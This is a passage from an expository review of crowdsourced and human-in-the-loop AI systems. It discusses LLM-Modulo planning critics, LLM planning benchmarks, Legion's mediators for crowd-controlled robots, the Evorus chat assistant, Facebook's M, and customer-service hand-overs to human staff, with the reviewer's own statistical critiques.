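where C again counts the possible choices. So chance alone would produce this result about 29% of the time. Workers also couldn't see who had written a criticism. If there was a real difference, it must have come from the content, and a question about an entrance fee is easier to deal with than a complaint that a club is no fun. The 2014 paper mentions this possibility and calls the results "not entirely conclusive", a phrase missing from the 2017 version.

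The 2017 paper adds a separate test of the full system, including the timetable. Ten computer science students made suggestions for a city they knew, using both AI-MIX and a stripped-down version. Eleven others then voted on the two finished plans without knowing which system had produced which, and seven chose the full system's plan. If all eleven had chosen at random, the full system would have won seven or more votes about 27% of the time.

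A larger vote on the same two plans wouldn't have settled much either, because each system had produced only one. The stripped-down version also lacked several features, so the vote can't show whether the to-do items or the timetable swayed people. The voters' reasons are more informative. One liked the full plan because "I don't need to think at all", while those who favoured the other plan preferred a day that wasn't regimented. Mobi's users had also been split between wanting a complete schedule and wanting a loose set of ideas.

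There is therefore good evidence that simple alerts help a crowd, but only suggestive evidence that AI-MIX's richer planner adds to the benefit.

### Language models in the crowd's place

Workers left 38 of the planner's 45 criticisms unanswered, and a requester can't make someone paid 20 cents do better. A program can send every criticism back to a language model and ask for a new plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed such a system in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. Subbarao Kambhampati had also worked on AI-MIX.

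In LLM-Modulo, a language model drafts a plan and passes it to a set of critics. *Hard critics* are programs that check correctness, such as whether the plan keeps to the budget or whether each action's preconditions hold at that point in the plan. *Soft critics* assess style and preferences, and may be language models. A critic can simply reject the plan, list one fault or all of them, or suggest a replacement for part of it. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until the plan passes every hard critic or the round limit is reached.

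If the hard critics are *sound*, meaning that they never accept a plan that breaks their rules, the system never returns such a plan either. It may fail to return any plan, because it depends on the model to propose one that the critics accept. The guarantee covers only what is in the rules, so a budget critic with last year's hotel prices could approve a trip the traveller can't afford.

Kambhampati and colleagues don't involve people in the loop of drafting and checking plans. An expert helps build the critics' model once for each subject area, and the user clarifies the request once for each problem. One reason is the time it would take to correct every draft. The other is that a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer. This is called the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

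In reported tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, produced a correct plan only about 12% of the time on its own. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan checker VAL, models reached 82% in Blocks World, a standard test of stacking blocks into a given arrangement, and 70% on a delivery problem. They reached only about 10% in a version of Blocks World with misleading names for the actions and objects, because they rarely proposed a valid plan, though VAL could still recognize one.

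In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) applied the method to travel again, using 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips. Critics checked such things as the budget, the room type and whether the listed places existed. Up to ten rounds of criticism raised GPT-4-Turbo's share of fully acceptable plans from 4.4% to 20.6%. Roughly four in five plans still failed, even though the critics applied the benchmark's own marking rules.

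Organizing the work better can help a great deal. *TriFlow* (2025) splits the job into retrieving facts, planning, and up to eight rounds of refinement. With GPT-4o, a model only slightly newer than GPT-4-Turbo, it reports 91.1% on the same 180 requests and 80% on the hardest requests.

### How far newer models plan unaided

Language models can plan, despite earlier claims that they can't. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks from eight areas of an international planning competition. The models had no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked every plan. The planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task. The researchers also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a planner, to test whether the models relied on familiar words.

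| | Tasks solved, of 360 | With names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner tested) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks that involved making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks that involved directing planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight areas despite the scrambled names, so memory may have helped there. But in the four areas it never recognized, it lost only seven tasks in total.

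These results weaken the case for having a planner find the plan, but a checker is still needed. Even the best model failed on 115 tasks, and without VAL a user would have no reliable way to tell its valid plans from its invalid ones. Planners also need much less computing power, typically solving these tasks in seconds on one processor core, while the models need clusters of specialized chips.

The benefit of adding a planner now depends heavily on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), models translated a written request into PDDL and corrected the translation using error reports, and a conventional planner found the plan. On four sets of problems from the PlanBench benchmark, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 7–49% to 90–100%. Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved at least 96% of each set on its own, did not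 improve.

The planner didn't help either model with trips between cities joined by direct flights. GPT-5.4 solved about 5% alone and 3% with the planner, while Gemini 3 Flash solved about 98% either way. Another language model graded the answers, a method that La Malfa and colleagues call brittle, so part of the gap between the two models may come from the grader. Translation also carries the same risk of misinterpretation as in AI-MIX, because if the model using the planner drops one of the user's conditions, the planner will return a correct solution to the wrong problem.

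### Needs that nobody states

Travel planning remains difficult for AI models when the traveller doesn't state everything they want. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on invented but consistent data about flights, hotels, attractions and car hire, and scored their plans with fixed rules. On the 533 requests that had a solution, the best model, GPT-5.6, produced a fully acceptable plan 46.2% of the time, and the median model did so 6.6% of the time.

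GPT-5.6 passed every other kind of check on at least 86.7% of the tasks where that check applied, but met the travellers' unstated needs on only 46.3%. The benchmark derives those needs from a table of the facilities required by each type of traveller, such as a disabled person or a family with children. A critic with access to that table could list every missing facility, much as AI-MIX uses its *visit* action to bring up the entrance fee. But somebody would have to write the table, and real travellers may want things that aren't in it.

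*Trip+* (2026) found a similar weakness in Gemini 3.1 Pro's valid plans. The plans reliably handled dates, hotels, party size and budget, but 99% had a pacing problem, such as an overfull schedule, too little rest or tight connections. That figure may partly reflect a strict standard, but Mobi's user had also complained about pacing 14 years earlier.

Zhang and colleagues had dealt with that kind of complaint by asking the travellers. One user objected to crossing the city too often and another to a day packed with too many islands, so the researchers entered both objections as to-do items. After a few more tasks, workers had removed the unwanted stops and moved meals to reasonable hours. People who edit an AI agent's plan before it runs can add missing limits in the same way.

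## Several workers steering one robot in real time

Mobi's workers took turns editing a plan, and an edit could take several minutes without doing harm. A moving robot needs its next command within about a second, so TurKit's rounds of voting are far too slow. Relying on one worker would be fast enough, but that worker may misread the instructions, lose their connection or leave. Legion has several workers press keys at the same time and merges their input into one stream of commands. *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) describes the system and compares five ways of merging the input.

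### Sharing a screen with a crowd

The requester draws a box around part of their computer screen, writes instructions in plain language, and lists the keys workers may press and the areas they may click. Legion streams video of the box to the workers' browsers and passes their commands to the program in the box as if the requester had entered them. It ignores any key that isn't on the list, which limits what a malicious worker can do. The program needs no changes, so Legion can work with a robot's control page or a spreadsheet.

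When a connection slows down, Legion drops video frames instead of queueing them, because delayed video is worse than jerky video for steering a robot. It also divides the screen into a grid and treats all clicks in one square as the same input, since two people aiming for the same button rarely click the same pixel.

Legion is only fast if workers are already there, so it keeps a small pool of them waiting, pays them for the wait, and gives them a simple typing game to play. In the tests, the researchers started once at least three workers had arrived, which usually took less than a minute. They measured the remaining delay by showing workers random letters to type. The delay averaged 0.85 seconds, including the workers' reaction time, though real tasks require more thought than copying a letter.

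Bolt, a later system that Walter Lasecki helped develop, avoids even that delay by collecting answers in advance for situations that might arise in the next few seconds. The University of Michigan's *crowdsourcing in milliseconds* (2018) describes this as a "look-ahead approach" that can return a crowd's response within milliseconds.

### Five input mediators

An *input mediator* is the rule that turns simultaneous commands from several workers into one command. Legion has five:

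- *Solo* gives one worker direct control. If that worker leaves, the robot stops.
- *Mob* forwards every key press from every worker in the order it arrives. The majority tends to get its way because it presses more keys. This is tolerable for a robot, but five people typing the same 7 into a spreadsheet would produce 77777.
- *Vote* divides time into one-second periods called *epochs*. At the end of each epoch, it counts every worker's latest key press as a vote and sends the winning command. Workers who have recently agreed with the others have more weight.
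- *Active* gives a randomly chosen worker direct control and replaces them, again at random, if they press nothing for five epochs.
- *Leader* gives direct control to the worker with the highest weight and reconsiders the choice at the start of each epoch. The others keep pressing keys. Their presses don't reach the robot, but they help determine who leads next.

After each epoch, the leader mediator updates every worker's weight w:

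w(t+1) = αw(t) + (1 − α) · (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

Here *a* is a list of the share of the worker's key presses that went to each key, and *c* is the same list for the whole crowd. The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have no keys in common. The constant α, which is less than 1, sets how much a worker's past record counts.

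Suppose α is 0.8 and five workers each press one key during an epoch. Four press forward and one presses left. With the keys in the order left, forward, right, the crowd's list is c = (0.2, 0.8, 0), and its length is √(0.04 + 0.64) = 0.825. A worker who pressed forward has a = (0, 1, 0) and a similarity of 0.8/0.825 = 0.97. The worker who pressed left scores 0.2/0.825 = 0.24.

If the worker who pressed left was leading with a weight of 0.70, their weight falls to 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.61. Another worker, who had 0.65 and pressed forward, rises to 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.71 and takes over for the next epoch. A bad leader can lose control within a second if the others notice the mistake and press something else.

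### How a vote can steer into an obstacle

Suppose a robot can pass a box on either side. Three workers want it to go left, two want it to go right, and all five workers' inputs count equally.

| Second | Three workers going left | Two workers going right | Winning command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, left, left | Right, right | Left, 3–2 |
| 2 | Forward, nothing, nothing | Right, right | Right, 2–1 |
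| 3 | Forward, forward, forward | Right, right | Forward, 3–2 |

After the first second, the robot points past the left side of the box. Two of the workers going left then pause to see whether the turn has worked, so the other group wins the second vote and turns the robot back towards the box. Because the video and the workers' reactions lag by most of a second, the workers going left are still responding to an image of a clear path in the third second, and they drive the robot into the box. Each group had a sound plan, but the winning commands together followed neither plan.

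A single leader would have got past by pressing left, forward, forward. This works only if the same person stays in charge for the whole manoeuvre or hands over to someone planning the same route. Lasecki and colleagues suggest that a future mediator could group workers by strategy and choose each new leader from the old leader's group.

### The robot and the spreadsheet

The researchers tested all five mediators on a Rovio, a cheap webcam on wheels that drifted badly to the left when commanded to go straight. Workers had to drive it a few feet, around several obstacles, to a tea kettle. Each mediator had ten runs of up to ten minutes each.

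| Mediator | Runs completed, of 10 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 101.7 s |
| Active | 10 | 165.7 s |
| Mob | 8 | 205.8 s |
| Vote | 8 | 232.4 s |
| Solo | 4 | 56.0 s |

Solo looks fast because workers who didn't finish quickly tended to disconnect, which left only the good runs in the average. Three local students, who drove the robot three times each, averaged 46.3 seconds. About three workers pressed a key in a typical epoch, so a run with the leader mediator took roughly five minutes of human work, compared with 46 seconds for one student.

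Lasecki and colleagues report that runs were significantly faster under leader than under active, and conclude that it helps to choose the person in charge by agreement instead of at random. Their evidence is weak. The times varied widely, with standard deviations of 81 seconds for leader and 166 for active. With that much variation, a standard test on two independent sets of ten runs gives t ≈ 1.1, well short of significance. They seem to have used a test for matched pairs, but they don't describe any matching. The two failures under vote could also be due to chance, because if leader and vote were equally reliable, both failures would fall among the vote runs about 24% of the time.

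The spreadsheet test gives much clearer evidence against voting. Workers had to copy a table from a photograph of a whiteboard into a Google spreadsheet. Vote failed in all ten runs, while active and leader each succeeded in nine. A worker could start with any cell and had dozens of keys to choose from, so two people seldom pressed the same key in the same second. Leader was again faster than active on average, at 78.2 seconds against 100.0, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It seems to matter a lot that one person is in charge at a time and can be replaced, while how the software picks that person may matter less.

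### Paying for agreement

Each worker earned 5 cents if the crowd completed the task, plus a bonus of up to 10 cents. The bonus depended on how long the task took and how closely the worker had agreed with the crowd. Legion can calculate agreement without the right answer, so it can use this measure on a new task in an unfamiliar room.

But agreement is only a proxy for correctness. If one worker spots a cable on the floor and presses back while everyone else presses forward, that worker loses money, has less weight in later decisions, and becomes less likely to lead. With about three workers active at a time, two could overrule the third. TurKontrol also uses agreement as a proxy for correctness.

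Paying for agreement also gives workers a reason to copy. An early version of Legion showed workers which command it had chosen, and they quickly learned to press the same key to raise their scores. The researchers then hid the chosen command and showed each worker only whether the interface had last followed that worker or the crowd. This made copying harder, but it confused workers when they pressed right and the robot went left. Several emailed to say that they had followed the instructions and the robot wasn't responding. The researchers suspect that workers who felt ignored gave up sooner.

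In *co-pilot mode*, the requester operates the program with a weight so high that they always lead, and the crowd takes over if the requester steps away. Workers can earn the largest bonus by copying the requester, which is useful because they learn how that person wants the job done.

The leader mediator also gives up much of the protection a crowd is supposed to offer, because the leader's commands go straight to the robot and the other workers can object only afterwards. Lasecki and colleagues accept that where errors have serious consequences, it may be better to wait for more agreement. A toy robot does little harm if it bumps into a kettle, but a driverless taxi can injure people. Companies that run such taxis generally leave the driving to the car and have remote staff advise it.

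### Other ways to merge commands

In *Real-time Opinion Aggregation Methods for Crowd Robotics* (2015), Salisbury, Stein and Ramchurn thought a drone would need faster reactions than a leader could provide. They built CrowdDrone, in which workers fly a simulated drone with the arrow keys, and compared the mob and leader methods with two new ones. In all, 480 Mechanical Turk workers took part, with 4 to 13 active in each run.

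*Real-time majority* resembles Legion's vote but doesn't wait for an epoch to end. Whenever someone presses a key, it recounts each worker's latest press from the past two seconds and sends the winning command.

*Real-time Borda* adapts an election method in which voters rank the options and higher ranks earn more points. Workers don't have time to rank options while flying a drone, so the software infers a ranking from each key press. A press of the forward key gives 3 points to forward, 2 to staying put and 1 to backward. In a separate election on turning, the same press gives 2 points to flying straight and 1 each to left and right. The software combines the two winners, so the drone can turn while it moves.

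The published scores should make such combinations unusual. Forward must get more than half of the presses to beat staying put, and left must get more than half to beat flying straight. They can't both have a majority, so the drone could move and turn together only after an exact tie, such as two presses for forward and two for left. Ties may have been common with only four or five people voting at a time, or the software may have differed from the published formula.

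In one test, workers flew the drone through rings arranged in a figure of eight. The drone took 1.8 seconds less to fly from one ring to the next with Borda than with leader. Majority kept the drone 10 cm closer to the ideal path than leader did, and mob kept it 15 cm closer. In the other test, walls appeared in front of the drone as it flew down a corridor. It began to turn after 1.2 seconds with Borda and 1.6 seconds with mob. With leader, the drone received no commands for 12.5 seconds of every minute, because commands came only as fast as one person pressed keys. Salisbury and colleagues conclude that leader is "often unsuitable" for flying a drone.

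The tests favoured voting more than Legion's did, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. The rings marked out a single route and each new wall left only one gap, so workers never had to choose between two equally good routes, which is where voting is likely to fail. CrowdDrone also paid people for voting, whatever they voted for, so a leader had less reason to be quick or careful than one in Legion. Mob's good result also depended on well-meaning workers. In his doctoral thesis, *Crowd Robotics*, Salisbury (2018) reports that he detected no malicious workers in the experiments, but warns that a single one could take the drone off course by repeatedly pressing a key.

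The thesis also describes the work of keeping a crowd available. Salisbury's software posted a new job on Mechanical Turk every ten seconds to stay near the top of the list, and withdrew each one after three minutes. If recruitment slowed, people in the waiting room got bored and left, which made the wait longer for the others and drove more of them away. Somebody had to watch for this and either raise the pay or try again later.

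More recent work on teams of robots often avoids merging operators' commands. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026) describes a system that lets two people share a virtual map and control three robots. An operator takes a "control lease" on a robot, which stops the partner from sending it conflicting commands. In a test with 18 pairs, people coordinated better when they shared a map in the same physical space than when each had a separate one. A lease gives the robot one consistent plan, as Legion's leader does, but the other person can't take over simply by disagreeing.

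### Driving lessons from a crowd

A robot can also learn from a crowd's commands and eventually drive itself. In *Crowdsourcing for closed-loop control* (2010), Osentoski, Crick and colleagues invited people to steer a small robot through a maze from their web browsers. They collected 276 demonstrations from 132 people, each driving alone. A learning program then built a *decision tree*, which chooses a command through a series of branching questions about what the robot senses.

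Some drivers saw live video, while others saw only blue shapes showing where the robot had detected the maze's printed markers. Drivers with video finished 36.3% faster but hit the walls more than twice as often (1.15 times per run versus 0.45). The robot learned better from the drivers who saw only the shapes, both in the original maze and in one with different angles and distances, probably because those drivers based their decisions on the same information the robot had. Someone watching video might turn because of a wall the robot couldn't see, and the decision tree could not represent that reason.

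Later projects also gave each person a separate robot. *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019) builds on a platform that lets many remote users control robot arms at the same time, using smartphones as motion controllers. Separate robots avoid conflicting commands, but the conflicts can reappear in the training data. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of a person who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. The grip works for that person but may be unreliable when the robot copies it, so the researchers select demonstrations that the robot can reproduce.

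In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) measured how much untrained people's demonstrations help. They put a two-armed robot in a university café, where visitors could keep the sweets they picked up with it. Over two weeks, 231 people used the robot in 817 sessions, but they spent 36% of the time playing, which included trying to unwrap the sweets with its grippers.

The researchers also recorded expert demonstrations of six tasks. Adding the crowd's data to the experts' made the robot worse at four of them. Training the robot on all the data first and then on the expert data alone worked better. It then outperformed a robot trained only on expert data at four tasks and roughly matched it at a fifth. Its success rate at picking a sweet from a bin rose from 20% to 40%. But on the sixth task, dispensing jelly beans into a cup, its score fell from 48.9 out of 100 to 19.7. Mirchandani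 and colleagues note that visitors had done that task in especially varied ways.

Companies now pay people to produce this sort of data on a much larger scale. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day guiding a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. Other workers record videos without a robot. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on men and women who film themselves doing housework, and *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) covers a start-up that pays gig workers for similar videos and whose customers include three leading AI laboratories. A video of someone washing a pan doesn't include the commands a robot would need to wash one. It also can't show how to recover from the robot's own mistakes, which is one reason to collect corrections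 while a robot is working.

### Asking the crowd only when the software is unsure

Legion:AR uses a crowd to teach software to recognize what people are doing. The software can then, for example, prompt someone with a cognitive disability who has lost track while making dinner. Lasecki, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Real-Time Crowd Labeling for Deployable Activity Recognition*, start with a *hidden Markov model*, which estimates the current activity from sensor readings and the previous activity. In their test home, the person wore a wrist reader that detected electronic tags on household objects.

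Legion:AR streams live video to several workers only when its model can't identify an activity confidently. The workers type a name for the activity or click on one that another worker has suggested. The software groups matching labels entered within 15 seconds of each other, allowing about one typing error for every five letters. Each worker may miss some activities but will usually report the rest in the right order, so the software can link the overlapping lists into one sequence. It then trains the model on those labels to recognize the same activities later.

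Workers can see one another's answers here, although this caused trouble in Legion. Seeing them helps workers use the same wording, since the model would otherwise treat "making breakfast" and "preparing breakfast" as separate activities. But mistakes can also spread from worker to worker, as in TurKit. The suggestions include the model's own guess too, so tired workers might confirm its errors.

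The researchers tested the system on eight recordings of household activities, with groups of five volunteers. When the model learned from a group's labels, 90.2% of the activities it reported were correct, and it found every activity that took place. When it learned from one person's labels, 66.7% of the activities it reported were correct, and it found 78% of those that took place. Five people working together named 90% of the objects in use, while one person working alone named 48%. The groups also caught details missed by an expert who could pause and replay the video.

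Labelling a 90-second segment cost less than 10 cents, but strangers had to watch someone at home. Legion:AR can cover people with a coloured silhouette, which caused new workers to miss only one label in a repeat of the test. It can also send a phone alert that lets the person refuse before the video is sent. For emergencies, the researchers recommend sharing the video unless the person objects, because someone who has fallen may be unable to answer.

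The savings depend on how soon the model can work without help, which the tests didn't measure. The same question arose with Evorus, a crowd-run chat assistant, over months of real conversations.

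## A crowd-run assistant that automates itself step by step

Evorus began with workers doing nearly everything, and its designers then gave parts of the job to software while people kept using the system. The more common plan is to record human conversations until there are enough to train a replacement, then switch over. Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018) point out in *Evorus* that this plan makes the requester pay for all the training data before finding out whether the replacement works. Evorus instead puts workers and software in the same chat room, where even a mediocre chatbot can help as long as the workers discard its bad suggestions.

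### Voting on what to say

Users wrote to Evorus through Google Hangouts and could ask for anything. Each conversation started with one Mechanical Turk worker, and up to four more joined. Workers can propose a reply, or upvote and downvote the replies that others propose. Proposing a reply automatically counts as an upvote for it. Evorus sends a reply as soon as

upvotes − 0.5 × downvotes ≥ 0.4 × active workers

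where the active workers are those in the conversation when the reply was proposed. With five workers the threshold is 2, so the proposer needs one supporter. If somebody downvotes the reply before the supporter acts, the total reaches only 1.5 and the reply needs a third upvote. Three workers can always outvote the other two.

With only one or two workers, the threshold is below 1, so the proposer's own vote is enough to send a reply. About 22% of the workers' messages were sent this way, unchecked by anyone else. For the rest, at least one other person or program had to approve the reply first, which is more protection than a robot had under Legion's leader.

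No one can veto a reply. Once Evorus sends one, it clears all the other suggestions because they may no longer fit the conversation, and later downvotes have no effect. Workers earn points toward bonus pay for voting, for agreeing with the outcome, and for proposing a reply that Evorus sends, so software that does any of these things saves money.

### Chatbots, old answers and an automatic voter

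The first route to automation is to let developers plug in chatbots that propose replies alongside the workers. Evorus has to learn which chatbot suits which message, and it ranks them by multiplying two numbers. One is an estimate of how often workers accept the chatbot's replies:

P(bot) = (replies accepted + 24.9) / (user messages since the chatbot joined + 83)

The constants give a new chatbot a starting value of 0.3, as if workers had already accepted about 25 of its replies to 83 messages. Over the next 17 messages, the estimate rises to 0.349 if they accept ten replies and falls to 0.249 if they accept none.

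The other number measures how closely the new message resembles those the chatbot has answered well. Evorus represents each message by the average of its *word vectors*, lists of numbers that place words with related meanings near one another. It then compares the message's distance from the chatbot's past successes, d₁, with its distance from the average user message, d₂:

similarity = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

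A question about rain in Boston might be at distance 1 from a weather chatbot's past successes and 3 from the average message. Its similarity would be 0.75, and a new weather chatbot would score 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. Evorus calls the chatbot with the highest score and a random lower-ranked one, so that a chatbot that starts poorly still has a chance to improve its record.

Evorus can also reuse the crowd's earlier answers. It started with 3,814 user messages from Chorus, an older crowd-run assistant, and the replies that workers had approved without any downvotes. When a new message arrives, Evorus finds the two replies whose original messages were most similar to it and proposes one of those replies at random. The collection grows with every conversation, without any retraining.

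The third route is a *vote bot*, a program trained on 1,682 messages that workers had approved and 674 that they had downvoted. In testing it recognized 98% of the good messages but only 13% of the bad ones, so Huang and colleagues allowed it to upvote and never to downvote. (A learned blocker, which some researchers have built for robots, has the opposite job of stopping bad actions.)

They also calculated how sure the vote bot should be before voting. A correct vote saves 600 points that a worker would have earned. A wrong vote gets a bad reply sent about 69% of the time, and Evorus then owes 1,000 points to its proposer and 500 to each worker who upvoted it, of whom there are 0.569 on average. The expected loss is

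0.692 × (1,000 + 500 × 0.569) ≈ 889 points

A single vote therefore pays if the chance p that it is right is above about 60%, since 600p must exceed 889(1 − p). The researchers estimated that the best confidence threshold was 0.65 and used 0.7 to be safer. But the calculation counts only bonus payments, so it includes no extra penalty for a reply that misleads the user, whereas TurKontrol's utility function did penalize a bad text.

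### One message, from arrival to reply

One user asked about the weather in Afghanistan. A worker asked which city, and the user answered "Kabul". Suppose four workers were active at this point. Evorus ranks its chatbots and calls the top one, Weather Bot, which proposes Friday's forecast of cloud and a few showers. Evorus also calls a second chatbot at random. This might be Filler Bot, which has 13 stock phrases and offers to help with anything else. Meanwhile, a worker starts typing an answer from a weather website.

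In this later version of Evorus, a chatbot's reply needs two human upvotes. The vote bot votes only on workers' messages, so the programs can't approve one another's replies. Two workers upvote the forecast, Evorus sends it, and the other suggestions disappear. If the typed answer had been ready first, the vote bot could have upvoted it, but it would still have needed a person's support.

Workers can thus overrule the software by ignoring it or voting it down, but it cannot overrule them. They still let some mistakes through. When another user asked about the features of a new iPhone, several correct messages were followed by one from a chatbot that said "There is no iPhone 7." A worker then told the user that some automatic replies "don't even make sense".

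### Five months of conversations

Huang and colleagues ran Evorus for just over five months in 2017, during which 80 volunteers held 281 conversations. They first tried four chatbots and the vote bot, then turned off all the automation for comparison.

| | Automation on (from March) | Workers only (from May) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 113 | 129 |
| Share of replies from chatbots | 12.44% | 0% |
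| Human upvotes per reply sent | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Cost per reply sent | $0.142 | $0.211 |
| Replies sent per conversation | about 15.5 | 13.0 |
| Implied cost per conversation | about $2.21 | $2.74 |

Automation reduced human voting by 13.8% and the cost of each reply by about a third. The cost per conversation fell by closer to a fifth, because the automated conversations contained more replies. Even a fifth seems a lot for software that wrote one reply in eight and cast about a tenth of a vote per reply. The two periods were months apart and had different users, so part of the saving may have another cause. (The paper reports an average of 13.58 chatbot replies per conversation, but the chatbots' 12.44% share of replies implies about 1.9, the figure used here.)

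Many of the automated replies were also easy. Workers accepted 72% of one another's suggestions and 41.67% of Filler Bot's, the highest rate for any chatbot, although its suggestions did not depend on what the user had written. Replacing 12% of the messages with phrases such as "Can you provide some more details?" removes much less than 12% of the work.

In September the researchers added the learned ranking and two chatbots for specific tasks, and called chatbots about six times as often. The automated share rose only to 13.25%, partly because each chatbot reply now needed two votes instead of one. Evorus never picked Weather Bot for the wrong topic, but picked it for only 47% of the messages about weather. Evorus was designed to automate more over time, but this phase had 39 conversations in about two weeks, too few to show whether automation would keep growing.

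The evidence on quality is mixed. For the first phase, eight Mechanical Turk workers rated each conversation in a sample of 100 from 1 to 5. Conversations with automatic replies scored 0.10 higher for satisfaction and for comfort, but 0.30 lower for clarity and 0.36 lower for responsiveness. Huang and colleagues call the results similar and conclude that automation did no harm, which is a generous reading of the clarity and responsiveness scores. In the September phase, users rated the system themselves. The automated version averaged 4.5 from four users, and the version run by workers alone averaged 4.0 from nine, a difference that could easily be chance.

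Workers were present in every conversation, so all these scores measure the workers and software together. The deployment is decent evidence that imperfect software can join a live service without ruining it. It doesn't show how well the chatbots would have done alone, but they would probably have done badly, since workers rejected most of their suggestions. Workers also typically stayed until the end of the conversation. A program that writes one in eight messages reduces their bonuses, but workers still have to be present to write the rest.

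### Facebook's M

Facebook tried something similar with far more money. Its assistant M, launched inside Messenger in 2015, could book flights, order flowers and argue with a cable company. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, the software drafted a response to each message, and a contractor passed it on if it made sense or wrote a new one if it didn't. The software was supposed to learn from these corrections. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* quotes Alex Lebrun, who worked on the project: "Everything the trainers do, we record every step".

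David Marcus, the head of Messenger, said in November 2015 that he thought M had a good chance of scaling. Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders* reported that Facebook then had "a few dozen" employees serving a few hundred users. By 2017 Facebook had opened M to a few thousand of Messenger's 1.2 billion users. The design studio Big Medium quotes an MIT Technology Review article from that year in which M's leader, Laurent Landowski, said the team sometimes estimated that full automation would take three years or five, "But maybe it's 10 years or more."

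M closed on 19 January 2018. Later press reports said the software had never handled more than 30% of requests by itself. Facebook kept "M suggestions", a fully automatic feature that offered things like stickers and polls during chats. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) describes how M suggested making dinner plans when a reporter and her friend were discussing a novel with bloodless corpses in it.

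Facebook said it had learned a lot, and The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) notes that the company didn't want to explain the closure further. Cost is the most likely reason, but that is an inference from the staffing.

The cost could stay high even as the software improved. Suppose that 70 of every 100 requests take a contractor one minute each and the other 30 take 20 minutes each, for a total of 670 minutes. If the software learns to handle all 70 easy requests, it saves only about 10% of the contractors' time. The hard requests are also the slowest to automate, because each is unlike the last. M's users asked it to draw pictures, and somebody had it send parrots to a rival news organization. One such delivery is poor training data compared with a thousand recorded restaurant bookings.

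Automation hardly reduced two other kinds of work. A contractor still had to read every draft, including the good ones, and Facebook had to keep people on duty around the clock for more than two years.

### When a language model answers first

Language models can now write most replies in customer service, so companies can choose how much checking to keep. Airbnb has tried both extremes. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which people still approved every reply, as in Evorus. The 40 support staff saw two drafts from a language model for each customer message, chose the better one, and recorded whether they had used it and what information it lacked. Airbnb used their choices from more than 5,000 cases to retrain the model, and staff preferred the new model's drafts 60% of the time, against 33% for the old model's. Updating the model took weeks, down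 from three months when annotation was a separate step.

In another Airbnb system, the model replies to customers directly and people take over the exceptions. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an old version with a new one in a live test of about 2,700 users. In the old version, one model decided what to do and wrote the reply, so it could promise a human agent without having arranged one. In the new version, a large model explicitly decides whether to hand the customer over to a person, and a smaller model writes the reply but can't change that decision. Separate detectors send safety-related messages to staff regardless of what the large model decides.

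The new version offered to connect users to a person in 2.5% of its responses, down from 9.6%. The rate of actual hand-overs fell only slightly, from 8.56% to 8.20%, so most of the offers it stopped making had probably been unnecessary, but some customers still needed a person. At that hand-over rate, a service with millions of conversations a month would still send well over 100,000 of them to staff.

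The software also has to recognize those customers. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that a triage agent's hand-over decisions exceeded 90% in both precision (the share of its hand-overs that were warranted) and recall (the share of warranted hand-overs that it made). These are good results, but the agent could still miss nearly one in ten of the distressed customers who should reach a human.

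Neither Airbnb study estimates the cost of a hand-over, but employers' staffing decisions suggest that people remain a large part of it. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of 275 customer-service leaders. Only 21% said that their organizations had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. Contrary to most forecasts, 7% had already rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to.

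The best evidence on the time and goodwill lost in a hand-over comes from a randomized trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 remote gig workers in August 2024. Some of them supervised a language-model agent and took over when it failed. The agent handled standard requests, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. An algorithm checked for requests beyond the agent's abilities and for signs of frustration, and workers could also step in on their own initiative. The agent started 11,069 chats, and people took 65% of them over.

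| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Rating (out of 5) | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Algorithm flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |
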